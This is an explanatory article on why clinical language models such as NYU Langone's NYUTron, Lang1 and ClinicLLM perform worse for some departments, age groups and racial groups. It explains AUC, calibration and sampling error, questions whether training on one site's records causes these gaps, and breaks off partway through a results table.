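# Performance gaps by race, hospital department and age in clinical language models, and the role of training on one site's records

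## How clinical language models work and how their performance is compared between groups

Developers train or adapt clinical language models to read or write medical notes, such as discharge summaries, nursing notes and radiology reports. Some models predict whether a patient will die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Others assign diagnosis codes or draft text. Several of these models work less well for Black patients in some studies, and for patients of certain hospital departments or older people in others.

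A common explanation for performance gaps between groups is that the models were trained on a single hospital's records and so learned patterns specific to its patients and the way its staff write notes. This is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly. Judging it requires some knowledge of how a model uses a note to make a prediction. It also requires specifying how performance is measured, because two standard measures can rank the same two groups in opposite order.

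### From a note to a risk score

Many clinical language models follow a Google design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018). BERT is an encoder, which processes a whole passage at once and represents each word using the words on both sides of it. Chatbots use decoders, which produce text one piece at a time. Research has shifted towards decoders, but encoders need little computing power and suit tasks where the output is a label or a number.

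Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs only text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks 15% of them at random. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with blanks and 10% with random words, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Some are not blanked because the text the model processes in later use will have no blanks. The model predicts the original tokens from the surrounding words. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Over millions of notes the model learns, for instance, which drugs tend to appear near which diagnoses, but it has not yet been trained to predict which patients will return to hospital.

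The second stage, fine-tuning, needs labelled examples, such as discharge notes marked with whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. Developers replace the layer that predicted missing words with a small new one that has random starting values and outputs a probability. They then adjust all the parameters, old and new, to fit the labels. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a readmission model built this way.

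To score a new patient, software splits the discharge note into tokens and feeds them to the fine-tuned model, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the model flags every patient who scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will return to the hospital but also raises more false alarms.

Developers test a model on notes kept out of training. If those notes come from the same years as the training notes, the test is somewhat too easy. A temporal test, which uses notes written after the training period, is closer to real use, where every note is newer than the model.

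### The 512-token limit

BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens because of memory limits. Every token interacts with every other token, so the memory needed grows with the square of the text's length (Li, Wehbe and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird*).

Clinical notes are often much longer than 512 tokens. In MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from Boston, the average discharge summary runs to 1,435 words. Of the 33,660 physician notes in the same collection, 28,266 (84%) exceed 512 tokens, according to *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025). Developers can split a long note into chunks, score each one and combine the scores, or they can truncate the note, as Jiang's group did, by keeping only the first 512 tokens.

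Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Making the Most Out of the Limited Context Length*, tested how truncation affects accuracy by sliding a 512-token window along the discharge notes in MIMIC-III and fine-tuning a model to predict readmission from each position. Predictions were best from the beginning and end of a note and clearly worst from the middle. Taking half of the tokens from each end gave an AUC (an accuracy measure explained below) of 0.849, compared with 0.845 for the beginning alone. A model that accepts 4,096 tokens reached 0.864 from the beginning, so eight times as much text raised the AUC by about 0.02. The average loss from truncation on this task was therefore modest, but it could be larger for patients with long and complicated records. Truncation would create a gap between groups if one group's notes were longer or had the important facts further down.

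Clinical encoders no longer need this limit on input length. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that takes 8,192 tokens, enough for nearly any single note. Many of the models with documented performance gaps predate it.

### One hospital, one health system

Single-site training means training on the records of one hospital. A health system is a company or public body that may run several hospitals under one management and one records system. NYU Langone, where NYUTron was developed, has four hospitals and 350 outpatient sites in and around New York. Records from all of these sites cover more kinds of patients and more writing styles than records from one hospital, but they still come from a single organisation. The literature does not always distinguish training on one hospital's records from training on a whole health system's.

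The best-known single site is Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its records, with names and other identifying details removed, make up the MIMIC databases, which researchers anywhere can apply to use. MIMIC-III holds about two million notes on more than 40,000 intensive care patients. Its successor, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) present in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, also covers the rest of the hospital. *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality in cardiac surgery*, a study that uses MIMIC-IV, reports that version 3.0 has about 364,600 patients and 546,000 admissions between 2008 and 2022.

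Privacy law and hospital caution keep most other clinical notes unavailable to researchers, so the field relies heavily on this one hospital. Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 24 studies that tested clinical text models for fairness. Most of the public free text came from MIMIC or datasets derived from it, and every hospital in the studies was in the United States. Sounack's group gathered 20 clinical datasets from several countries to end the reliance on one source, but MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV still supply about 98% of the clinical tokens (2,813 million of 2,884 million).

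The possible harm from training on one hospital's records also depends on whether the records were used for pretraining, fine-tuning or both. ClinicalBERT, a widely used model, started from BERT, which had learned from books and Wikipedia. It then trained on biomedical papers and finally on the notes in MIMIC-III. A hospital in another city can then fine-tune the model on its own patients' records. Pretraining shapes which words and abbreviations the model handles well, while fine-tuning determines which of them it treats as signs of risk.

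### The measures

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model flags a patient and whether that patient returns. The true positive rate is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-returning patients whom it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging a patient.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists the interpretation that most people now use. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5, or 50%, is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. When researchers compute an AUC for older patients, they compare older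 patients only with one another.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but doctors would underestimate the danger. Calibration measures how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. To calculate calibration error, researchers usually sort patients into bins by predicted risk, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average those differences. Studies often leave calibration out. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, cite a review of 78 studies that tested existing models on new patients, 68% of which did not report calibration.

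The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, needs more caution in comparisons between groups because the score from random guessing depends on how common the outcome is. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 in every group, but its AUPRC equals the frequency of the outcome, which is 0.10 in a group where 10% of patients have the outcome and 0.20 where 20% do.

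*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted deaths in MIMIC-III from notes, vital signs and demographic data. Its AUC was 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients, a gap of three points. Its AUPRC was 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients, a gap of 17 points. Part of the AUPRC gap arises because random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the death rate, which was 9% for Black patients and 13% for all patients. Dividing AUPRC by the death rate, a rough correction, gives about 5 for Black patients and 4.7 for the whole test set. This removes the AUPRC disadvantage, but the smaller gap in AUC remains.

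McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC can also cause harm earlier, when developers use it to choose between models. Correcting the order of two neighbouring, wrongly ranked patients raises AUC by the same amount wherever they fall in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more if their scores are high. High scores belong mostly to groups in which the outcome is common. In a simulation of two groups with outcome rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the version with the best AUPRC raised accuracy for the 5% group and, under the more realistic of two procedures, lowered it for the 1% group. Choosing by AUC raised accuracy for both. On real datasets, the effect was clear only where the groups' outcome rates differed widely.

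Equalized odds is a fairness standard rather than a measure of accuracy. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines it as follows, where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's yes or no, $Y$ the true outcome and $A$ the group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

When $y=1$, the equation means that both groups have the same true positive rate, and when $y=0$, that they have the same false positive rate.

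### A lower AUC with fewer missed patients

A lower AUC for older patients does not necessarily mean that the model misses more of them. In an invented example, a model gives only a yes or a no for each of 100 younger and 100 older patients.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who return within 30 days | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 8 | 18 |
| Patients who do not return | 90 | 80 |
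| Of these, flagged by mistake | 18 | 56 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 70% |
| Precision | 31% | 24% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With a yes/no flag the AUC follows from the two rates. Draw one returning and one non-returning patient. The model ranks them correctly if it flags the first and not the second, which happens with probability TPR × (1 − FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If it flags both or neither, the pair is a tie and counts one half. Adding these up gives

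$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

which is (1 + 0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.80 for the younger patients and (1 + 0.9 − 0.7)/2 = 0.60 for the older ones.

The model misses two patients in each group, which is one in five of the younger patients who return and one in ten of the older ones. The AUC is lower for the older group because of the 56 false alarms. If a flag leads to a phone call from a nurse, older patients get more of the help, but nurses also spend more time on unnecessary calls. If it leads to a longer hospital stay instead, patients flagged by mistake are kept in hospital longer than they need to be.

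The low AUC still reflects a real weakness, because the model is poor at telling apart the older patients who will return from those who will not. A stricter threshold for older patients would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. A study that reports only the AUC does not show which kind of error is more common in a group. The model also fails equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 10 points higher for older patients and its false positive rate differs by 50 points between the groups. The AUC for all 200 patients together is 0.72, which does not describe either group.

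### Case mix

A model can have a lower AUC in one group even if its risk estimates are correct for everyone in it, because AUC depends on case mix, meaning how ill the patients in a group are and how much they differ from one another. AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, which is easier when some are nearly healthy and others very sick than when all are about equally ill.

In another invented example, a model gives every patient exactly the right risk. Among 200 younger patients, half have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 30%. About 32 will return, 30 of them from the higher-risk half, and the AUC is 0.76. Among 200 older patients, half have a risk of 25% and half a risk of 35%. About 60 will return, 35 of them from the higher-risk half, and the AUC is 0.56. The gap is 20 points even though every predicted risk is correct. Closing it would require new information that separates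 the older patients further, because better training could not improve these predictions.

The same pattern appears in real data. Riley's group studied QRISK2, a score for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, in 364 British general practices. The average AUC was 0.83, with an expected range of 0.76 to 0.88 in a new practice. AUC was lower in practices with older patients and higher where ages varied more, by about 0.05 for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, where every model had a higher AUC in specialist cancer centres than elsewhere.

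*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* concludes that a change in AUC between two settings reflects both the case mix and the correctness of what the model has learned, and that no single test of the difference can separate them. The same holds for two groups in one hospital. Calibration gives a partial check. If the predicted risks for older patients are badly off, case mix cannot fully explain the gap in AUC. Good calibration is less conclusive, because a model that assigned every older patient the group's average risk would also be well calibrated.

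### Sampling error

Part of any gap may be luck in which patients happened to be in the test. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, the typical distance between the measured value and the one that an endless supply of similar patients would yield. With $A$ for the AUC, $n_1$ patients who have the outcome and $n_0$ who do not, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

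where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Take a group with an AUC of 0.72 and 2,000 notes, of which 300 ended in readmission. Then $Q_1$ is 0.563, $Q_2$ is 0.603, and the standard error comes to 0.0175, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval reaches roughly 3.4 points either way. For the difference between two groups of this size the errors combine, and a gap has to exceed about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

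With 200 notes and 30 readmissions, the standard error rises to 5.6 points. Estimates for small minorities in a hospital's records are often this imprecise. In the study by Roller's group, the AUC for Hispanic patients was 0.97, eight points above the figure for White patients. But Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data, and a bootstrap test, which repeatedly redraws the test patients at random, found no significant difference. The much smaller disadvantage for Black patients, who made up 9% of the data, was significant.

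Many papers print a different, much smaller margin next to their AUCs, which is the spread across several training runs with different random starting points. This spread shows how stable the training is. It doesn't measure how much the AUC depends on which patients happened to be in the test set, because every run uses the same test patients.

### What might cause a gap

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, six candidates remain. Several can be at work together.

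- Few examples. A model may have had too few patients of one group to learn from. If so, the gap should shrink as examples are added, and the smallest groups should tend to fare worst. In Roller's data they did not: the model did worse for Black patients than for Asian patients, who made up only 2%.
- Case mix, as above. Here one would expect other kinds of model, including simple scores without any text, to do worse for the same group.
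- Note length. Truncation removes more from long notes, so a model that accepts longer text should narrow the gap.
- Differences in how notes are written. Anadria's group lists evidence that doctors describe patients of different groups in different words and treat them differently, and that groups differ in how readily they seek care. Departments have their own vocabulary as well.
- Biased labels. The label may be wrong more often for one group. NYUTron's developers counted a patient as readmitted if an admission note appeared in NYU Langone's own records within 30 days, so a patient who went to an unconnected hospital instead would wrongly carry the label "not readmitted". Labels that rest on human judgement can be worse still. In a German emergency department, a manual check by Roller's group found about 30% of the urgency labels to be false. Errors of this kind distort the training and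 the test alike, and a model can look accurate because it reproduces them.
- A change of hospital. Staff elsewhere use other templates and abbreviations and treat other patients, so a model may lose accuracy when it moves. That produces a gap between groups only if the loss falls harder on one group than on another. It cannot account for a gap that was already there when the developers tested the model at the hospital that trained it.

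## A readmission model at NYU Langone: gaps by department, age and race

NYUTron, the readmission model that researchers at NYU Langone built from the health system's own notes, worked much better in some departments than in others. Its AUC also fell with each decade of age after 40 and was somewhat lower for Black patients than for the other large racial groups. A later paper with some of the same authors linked gaps like these to training on a single hospital's records, but NYUTron was trained on notes from four hospitals. The NYUTron team tested the effect of the training site, but the main paper reports the results for all patients together, so they do not show whether the site affected the gaps.

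### Training on four hospitals' notes

Jiang and colleagues gave NYUTron the same design as BERT, with 109 million parameters, but pretrained it on clinical notes instead of the books and Wikipedia articles used for BERT. They collected 7.25 million notes, about 4.1 billion words, on 387,144 patients. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had signed the notes between 2011 and 2020. Tisch Hospital in Manhattan supplied 60% of the notes and NYU Langone Hospital–Brooklyn 18%. The rest came from the system's Long Island and orthopaedic hospitals.

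The team fine-tuned NYUTron on discharge notes labelled by whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. The full labelled set had 506,740 notes and excluded rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care because those are not acute admissions. The team trained the model on notes written up to May 2021. The temporal test used 53,916 notes from June to December of that year, about 11% of which were followed by readmission.

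NYUTron's AUC in the temporal test was 79.9%, the median of five training runs. On held-out notes from the same years as the training notes it was about 84%, so the AUC was roughly four points lower on newer notes. The team also trained a conventional model on the four items of LACE, an established readmission score: length of stay, whether the admission was an emergency, the patient's other illnesses, and recent emergency visits. Its AUC was about five points below NYUTron's. In a comparison with six physicians on 20 discharge notes, NYUTron identified 9 of the 11 patients who returned, while the median physician identified half of them with the same false positive rate.

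### The 2022 trial

From January to April 2022, the team ran NYUTron on live records. Each time a doctor signed a discharge note, software sent it to the model and stored the prediction. The trial had no comparison group and did not intervene in care, so it tested the accuracy of the predictions but not whether they helped anyone. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 were followed by readmission. NYUTron flagged 2,692 of those, a recall of 82.3%. The AUC was 78.7%, close to the temporal test result.

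Precision was 20.6%, so about one flagged patient in five was readmitted. Together, these figures imply that the model flagged about 13,100 patients, or 45% of everyone discharged, and that about 10,400 of the flags were false alarms. There were so many false alarms because the team flagged every patient with a predicted risk of 7% or more. They chose that threshold because it had caught over 80% of returning patients in earlier data.

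The main paper reports the trial's recall and precision for all patients together, but not by department, age or race. Both probably differed between groups, because the same 7% threshold applied to everyone. In a group with an average risk of 20%, most patients will score above 7%, so the model will miss few who are readmitted but flag many who are not. In a group with an average risk of 4%, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more readmissions.

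Physicians then reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had flagged correctly, 20 from each of the five largest departments. They judged 61 to be unplanned and 27 to have been preventable at the time of discharge. The model gave the planned readmissions an average risk of 82% and the unplanned ones 32%. The sample exaggerates this difference, because the team picked the highest- and lowest-scoring cases in each department. Even so, one would expect planned readmissions to score higher, because a discharge note may mention that the patient is due back for the next round of treatment, which makes the return easy to predict.

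The readmission label counts both planned and unplanned returns, so a department where many patients leave with a return date already in the note could have a high AUC for that reason alone. The size of this effect is unknown because the paper does not break down the physicians' findings by department.

### The gap between departments

The group results come from the temporal test. Jiang and colleagues found the highest AUC in neurology, at 90.12%. In internal medicine, it was 67.95% for non-oncology patients and 63.77% for oncology patients, which is 22 and 26 points lower than in neurology. When comparing an oncology patient who was readmitted with one who was not, the model gave the readmitted patient the higher score less than two-thirds of the time.

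Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large. Suppose the test included only 300 notes from neurology and 1,000 from internal medicine, with an 11% readmission rate in each. Hanley and McNeil's formula would then give a 95% margin of error of about 9 points for the difference between the two departments, less than half the gap the team found.

A shortage of examples is also an unlikely cause. Internal medicine and haematology-oncology are both among NYU Langone's five largest departments by number of patients, and neurology is not. When the team increased the number of fine-tuning notes from 10,000 to 392,336, the AUC for all patients also rose by only about two points.

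Case mix is a more plausible explanation, because internal medicine wards treat many people with several chronic illnesses, who may all have a similarly high risk of returning. If case mix explains the gap, the LACE model should also do much worse in internal medicine than in neurology, but the main paper gives its AUC only for all departments together.

The AUC for the whole system was 79.9%, although two large groups of patients had AUCs in the sixties. One reason is that the overall figure also counts comparisons between patients of different departments, which are often easy. In an invented example, a maternity ward and a cancer ward each discharge 100 patients, and 2 maternity patients and 25 cancer patients return. A model given only each patient's ward has an AUC of 50% within each ward, no better than chance. Across both wards its AUC is 75%, because most returning patients come from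 the cancer ward and most non-returning ones from maternity. Some of NYUTron's overall accuracy may likewise come from telling kinds of patient apart, which is of little use to a doctor choosing between patients on one ward.

The team also looked for an effect of writing style. It expected the AUC to be lowest in July, when new doctors in the United States start their training, because newcomers write notes differently. Averaged over 2013 to 2021, July had the second-lowest AUC, and its AUC varied most from year to year. But the differences between months were minor, and Jiang and colleagues write that they would need more years of data to confirm the idea. The result provides little evidence on whether differences in style between departments matter.

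### The decline with age

NYUTron performed best for patients aged 10 to 40. Its AUC then fell with each decade of age and was lowest for patients aged 80 to 90. That group was the largest of the nine age groups, so the training data did not lack older patients. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to older patients having more complex conditions and more illnesses at once.

Complexity could lower the AUC through case mix alone or by making the predictions worse. NYUTron accepts 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, while the average discharge note in the readmission data is about 960 words long. When the team cut long notes to 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, the AUC rose with the number of words. Truncation could therefore contribute to the decline if older patients have longer notes, but the paper does not give note length by age.

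Calibration curves for each age group would partly test the case-mix explanation. The team published curves for the temporal test and the trial, and judged the model well calibrated overall, but these curves combine all ages.

Performance also declines with age on a quite different task. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests AI systems on diagnosing emergency patients who were then admitted to the hospital. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. All four systems did worse the older the patients were. The developers' own model fell from 0.802 in the youngest group to 0.718 in the oldest, and Nvidia's Nemotron model fell from 0.492 to 0.346. An F1 score for diagnoses does not depend on ranking patients by risk, so the narrow range of risk that lowers an AUC is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the decline. Older patients' records seem to be harder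 for language models more broadly.

### The smaller gap by race

Jiang and colleagues compared the five most frequent race categories in the records: White, Black, Chinese, Indian and "other race". The AUC was highest for Chinese patients and lowest for Black patients, and the team describes the variation as mild.

A mild gap between the best and worst of five groups is weak evidence of a real difference. Even if the true AUC were the same in all five, the measured AUCs would vary by chance. If the test included 2,000 notes on Chinese patients and 5,000 on Black patients, with AUCs near 80% and a readmission rate of 11%, the 95% margin for the difference would be about 4 points. It would be wider after adjusting for the choice of the highest and lowest groups. A gap of 2 or 3 points could therefore easily be due to chance. *EarlyDx* shows a similar pattern. Scores declined clearly with age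 but were roughly flat by race, where the differences were about as large as chance would produce in the smaller groups.

A model may treat groups unequally even when the gap in AUC is small, because the readmission label may be biased. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* examines four readmission models, including LACE, and argues that readmission measures use of hospital care rather than need for it. Use also depends on insurance, local hospitals' resources and people's willingness to seek care. A patient who needed to come back but could not afford to would count as a success. NYUTron learned from such labels, so it could underestimate the risk for people who face barriers to care, and its AUC would not reveal this.

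A lower AUC for Black patients also does not show which kind of error affects them. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared the error rates of several readmission scores, which use coded data instead of notes, at individual hospitals in Maryland and Florida. At most Maryland hospitals, LACE, one of these scores, wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients and missed a larger share of White patients. The racial differences also varied between hospitals in the same state, although the scores were the same everywhere. A racial gap can therefore depend on which hospital uses a model as well as where developers trained it. NYUTron's published AUCs by race combine patients from all its hospitals, which could hide such variation.

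### Where the single-hospital explanation came from

Jiang and colleagues wrote that the causes of the gaps "can be very complex" and did not blame single-site training. They discussed the causes in the paper's supplement and left a proper study to future work.

The single-hospital explanation appears in *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study of the same pretrained model. In their review of earlier research, they cite the NYUTron paper and write that clinical language models do worse for Black patients, in internal medicine and for patients over 80, "particularly when trained exclusively on data from a single hospital". But a page later, in describing their methods, they state that the pretraining notes came from staff at all four hospitals.

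Three of the six authors, including Jiang, had also worked on NYUTron, so they knew where its notes came from. The mismatch is most likely due to loose wording. The team had removed names from the paper for anonymous review, and the paper uses "hospital" throughout as a placeholder for the entire health system. With that meaning, the sentence is correct that all the training data came from one organisation.

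The word "particularly" is still a problem because it implies that the gaps are wider in models trained at one site than in models trained at several. The main NYUTron paper doesn't make that comparison. It reports the gaps for one model, which the team trained on records from all the system's hospitals and tested on patients of the same system, so the gaps appeared even without an unfamiliar patient population or style of note-writing. Rahman and colleagues themselves found a lower AUC for patients over 60 after fine-tuning on notes from all four hospitals.

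The training site may still matter. Gaps might be smaller in a model trained on ten health systems, or larger in one trained only at Tisch Hospital. A direct test would be to train the same model design on notes from one hospital and on the same number of notes from several, then compare the AUC for each department, age group and racial group on the same test patients. If the gaps narrowed as hospitals were added, that would support the explanation that training on one site's records contributes to them.

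### Manhattan and Brooklyn

The NYU team had built nearly everything such a test needs. To find out how well NYUTron would work at other hospitals, Jiang and colleagues pretrained one version on notes from Tisch Hospital in Manhattan, one on notes from the Brooklyn hospital and one on notes from all four hospitals. They fine-tuned each version once on Manhattan's discharge notes and once on Brooklyn's, then tested all six models at both hospitals.

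Pretraining on all sites gave the highest AUC at both hospitals. Fine-tuning on a hospital's own notes worked better than fine-tuning on the other hospital's notes, whichever pretrained model the team started from. The team therefore concluded that it is best to pretrain on every available site and fine-tune locally.

The advantage of pretraining on all sites could come from the variety of the notes or from their number. The experiment did not hold the amount of text constant: the full collection has 7.25 million notes, against 4.34 million from Manhattan and 1.34 million from Brooklyn. The benefit of local fine-tuning is clearer. Brooklyn's labelled notes produced a better model for Brooklyn than Manhattan's did, even though Manhattan's set is 2.6 times the size, so something about local patients or notes made up for having far fewer examples.

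Discharge notes are longer in Brooklyn than in Manhattan, averaging about 1,260 words compared with 855, based on the paper's totals. The model has a limit of around 400 words, so it gets nearly half of a typical Manhattan note but only a third of a typical Brooklyn one. The opening paragraphs therefore matter more in Brooklyn, and a model fine-tuned there can learn to use them better. The team did not test this, and the hospitals surely differ in other ways.

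For each combination of training and test site, the main paper reports the AUC for all patients. It does not report whether models trained on one hospital had wider gaps by age, race or department than models pretrained on all four. The experiment shows that the training site affects average accuracy, but the gap between young and old patients would not change if training at the wrong site lowered accuracy equally for both. The effect on average accuracy is probably why single-site training seems such a natural explanation for the gaps.

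### Moving the model to Boston

Jiang and colleagues also took NYUTron to a different health system. They used 52,726 discharge notes from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, about 6% of whom were readmitted, and fine-tuned NYUTron on samples of different sizes. As a rival they chose BioClinicalBERT, which has the same design and number of parameters but had learned from MIMIC's own notes during pretraining. With 100 fine-tuning notes the two models were about equal. With more, NYUTron was ahead:

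| Boston notes used for fine-tuning | NYUTron, AUC | BioClinicalBERT, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.22% | 53.64% |
| 10,000 | 65.56% | 59.14% |
| 42,180 | 67.04% | 63.24% |

NYUTron outperformed BioClinicalBERT, even though BioClinicalBERT had been pretrained on notes from the Boston test hospital. NYUTron was pretrained on a larger and more varied collection of notes, from all departments rather than only intensive care, and this evidently helped more than pretraining on the test hospital's own notes.

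NYUTron's AUC was still 13 points lower in Boston than in New York. Much of the drop must come from the task itself rather than from moving the model to another site, because the model with local pretraining did even worse. Intensive care patients have all been seriously ill, so their risk varies less, and the Boston data had about a ninth as many notes for fine-tuning.

In the reverse comparison, the team fine-tuned GatorTron, which was pretrained on University of Florida notes, MIMIC-III, and general and biomedical text, to predict readmission at NYU Langone. NYUTron did better with 1,000 local notes for fine-tuning, but with the full set GatorTron's AUC was 80.1% and NYUTron's was 79.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. With enough local examples, the source of the pretraining notes made almost no difference to average accuracy. The main paper doesn't report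 results by group for this comparison or the one in Boston.

### Lang1, the successor

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Lang1, a newer family of decoder models from NYU Langone with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The team pretrained them on equal shares of clinical text and text from the internet. The clinical text has 14.5 times as many words as NYUTron's and covers 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023. The team fine-tuned the models on NYUTron's labelled notes, again cut to 512 tokens, and tested them on 97,586 discharge notes from 2024. The 1-billion-parameter version had an AUC of 76.5%. Both it and NYUTron did worse on the 2024 notes than on notes from 2021.

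The Lang1 team also tested how much performance a model loses when it is trained at a different site from the one where it is used. They fine-tuned one copy of the 1-billion-parameter model on New York notes and another on MIMIC-III notes, which come from Boston, then tested both in Boston. The New York copy had an AUC of 66.4% and the Boston copy 67.7%. This difference is within the margin of error and much smaller than the 22-point gap between neurology and internal medicine in NYUTron's results. With Llama 3.2, a general model of about the same size from Meta, training on New York notes gave the better result in Boston, 60.8% against 58.3%. The New York set was much larger, and when the team cut it to the size of the Boston set, the two results were similar. All these figures are averages over every patient, so they could hide a loss confined to one small group.

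Jiang and colleagues break down Lang1's results on the 2024 readmission test by age, race, ethnicity, sex and home borough, but not by department, where NYUTron's gaps were widest. The transfer results have no breakdown by group.

| | NYUTron, 2021 notes | Lang1, 2024 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ages with the highest AUC | 10 to 40 | 10 to 15 |
| Ages with the lowest AUC | 80 to 90 | 85 to 90 |
| Racial group with the highest AUC | Chinese | Middle Eastern or North African |
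| Racial group with the lowest AUC | Black | Asian Indian |
| Department with the highest AUC | Neurology | Not reported |
| Department with the lowest AUC | Internal medicine | Not reported |

Both models have the same weakness at the oldest ages, even though half of Lang1's pretraining text came from outside the health system. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining on a single organisation's notes causes the weakness. The labelled notes were still NYU Langone's own, so fine-tuning on one system's patients may still contribute.

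The order of the racial groups changed between the NYUTron and Lang1 studies. Indian patients were among the five groups in the NYUTron analysis and did not come last there. The two breakdowns are not fully comparable, because the Lang1 team used finer categories. The team left out groups so small that either all or none of the patients were readmitted, since an AUC cannot be calculated for them. Other small groups probably remained, with imprecise AUCs. The team ranked the groups by average AUC and did not test whether the differences were larger than chance. Nothing in the two papers suggests that one racial group is consistently at a disadvantage in NYU Langone's readmission models, but neither study measured the gaps precisely enough to rule it out.

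Lang1 also did better for women than for men and for children than for adults. By borough, its AUC was highest for patients from Brooklyn and lowest for those from Queens. A lack of notes is unlikely to explain the Queens result, since Queens accounts for about a quarter of the hospital notes in the pretraining data, second only to Brooklyn.

Some patients in the 2024 test had stayed at NYU Langone before, and their earlier notes were in the training data. When the team removed these patients from the test, the AUC rose slightly, from 76.5% to 77%, even though having trained on their notes could have helped the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the AUC rose because the returning patients were harder to predict. Their average age was 55, compared with 42 for the other patients, and 41% of them were non-white, compared with 36% of the others.

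## The same model compared across four hospitals: possible causes and three kinds of fine-tuning

In 2024, Rahman and colleagues studied where NYU Langone's readmission model performs poorly, why, and whether different fine-tuning helps. They fine-tuned NYUTron's pretrained parameters on a different kind of note and called the new model ClinicLLM. At the smallest of the system's four hospitals, the new model was barely better than guessing. Its AUC was 16 points lower for patients above 60 than for young adults, but only one point lower for Black patients than for White patients. The smallest hospital gained most from fine-tuning on its own notes alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on one hospital's records causes the gaps.

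### Predictions from admission notes

ClinicLLM predicts from the history and physical note, which a doctor writes when a patient is admitted. Its predictions therefore come earlier than NYUTron's, which are based on the discharge note, but are made without information about how the stay went. Admission notes average about 1,200 words, so the 512-token limit cuts off roughly two-thirds of a typical one.

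The team collected 222,824 notes on 170,191 patients. They fine-tuned the model on 161,773 of the notes, from all four hospitals together, which they call global fine-tuning. A random test used other notes from the same period, December 2012 to June 2021. A temporal test used notes from July to December 2021 on patients who were new to the data. The AUC was 76.9% in the random test and 73.6% in the temporal test. NYUTron's AUC was 79.9% in its temporal test on discharge notes.

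The paper refers to the hospitals by number, but the counts of pretraining notes show that Hospital 1 is Tisch Hospital in Manhattan and Hospital 2 is the Brooklyn hospital. Hospitals 3 and 4 must be the Long Island and orthopaedic hospitals, but it is unclear which is which.

The temporal test gave these results for the globally fine-tuned model:

| Group | AUC (%) | AUPRC (%) | Calibration error | Readmission rate (%) | Fine-tuning notes |
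|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 74.60 | 34.10 | 0.21 | 14.8 | 102,275 |
| Hospital 2 | 73.04 | 29.69 | 0.22 | 13.7 | 51,545 |
| Hospital 3 | 69.90 | 20.70 | 0.27 | 9.7 | 4,502 |
| Hospital 4 | 51.20 | 14.40 | 0.42 | 14.4 | 3,451 |
| Under 18 | 75.21 | 26.53 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 24,147 |
| 18 to 35 | 80.81 | 23.88 | 0.26 | 8.5 | 16,707 |
| 35 to 60 | 74.69 | 31.07 | 0.21 | 11.3 | 40,937 |
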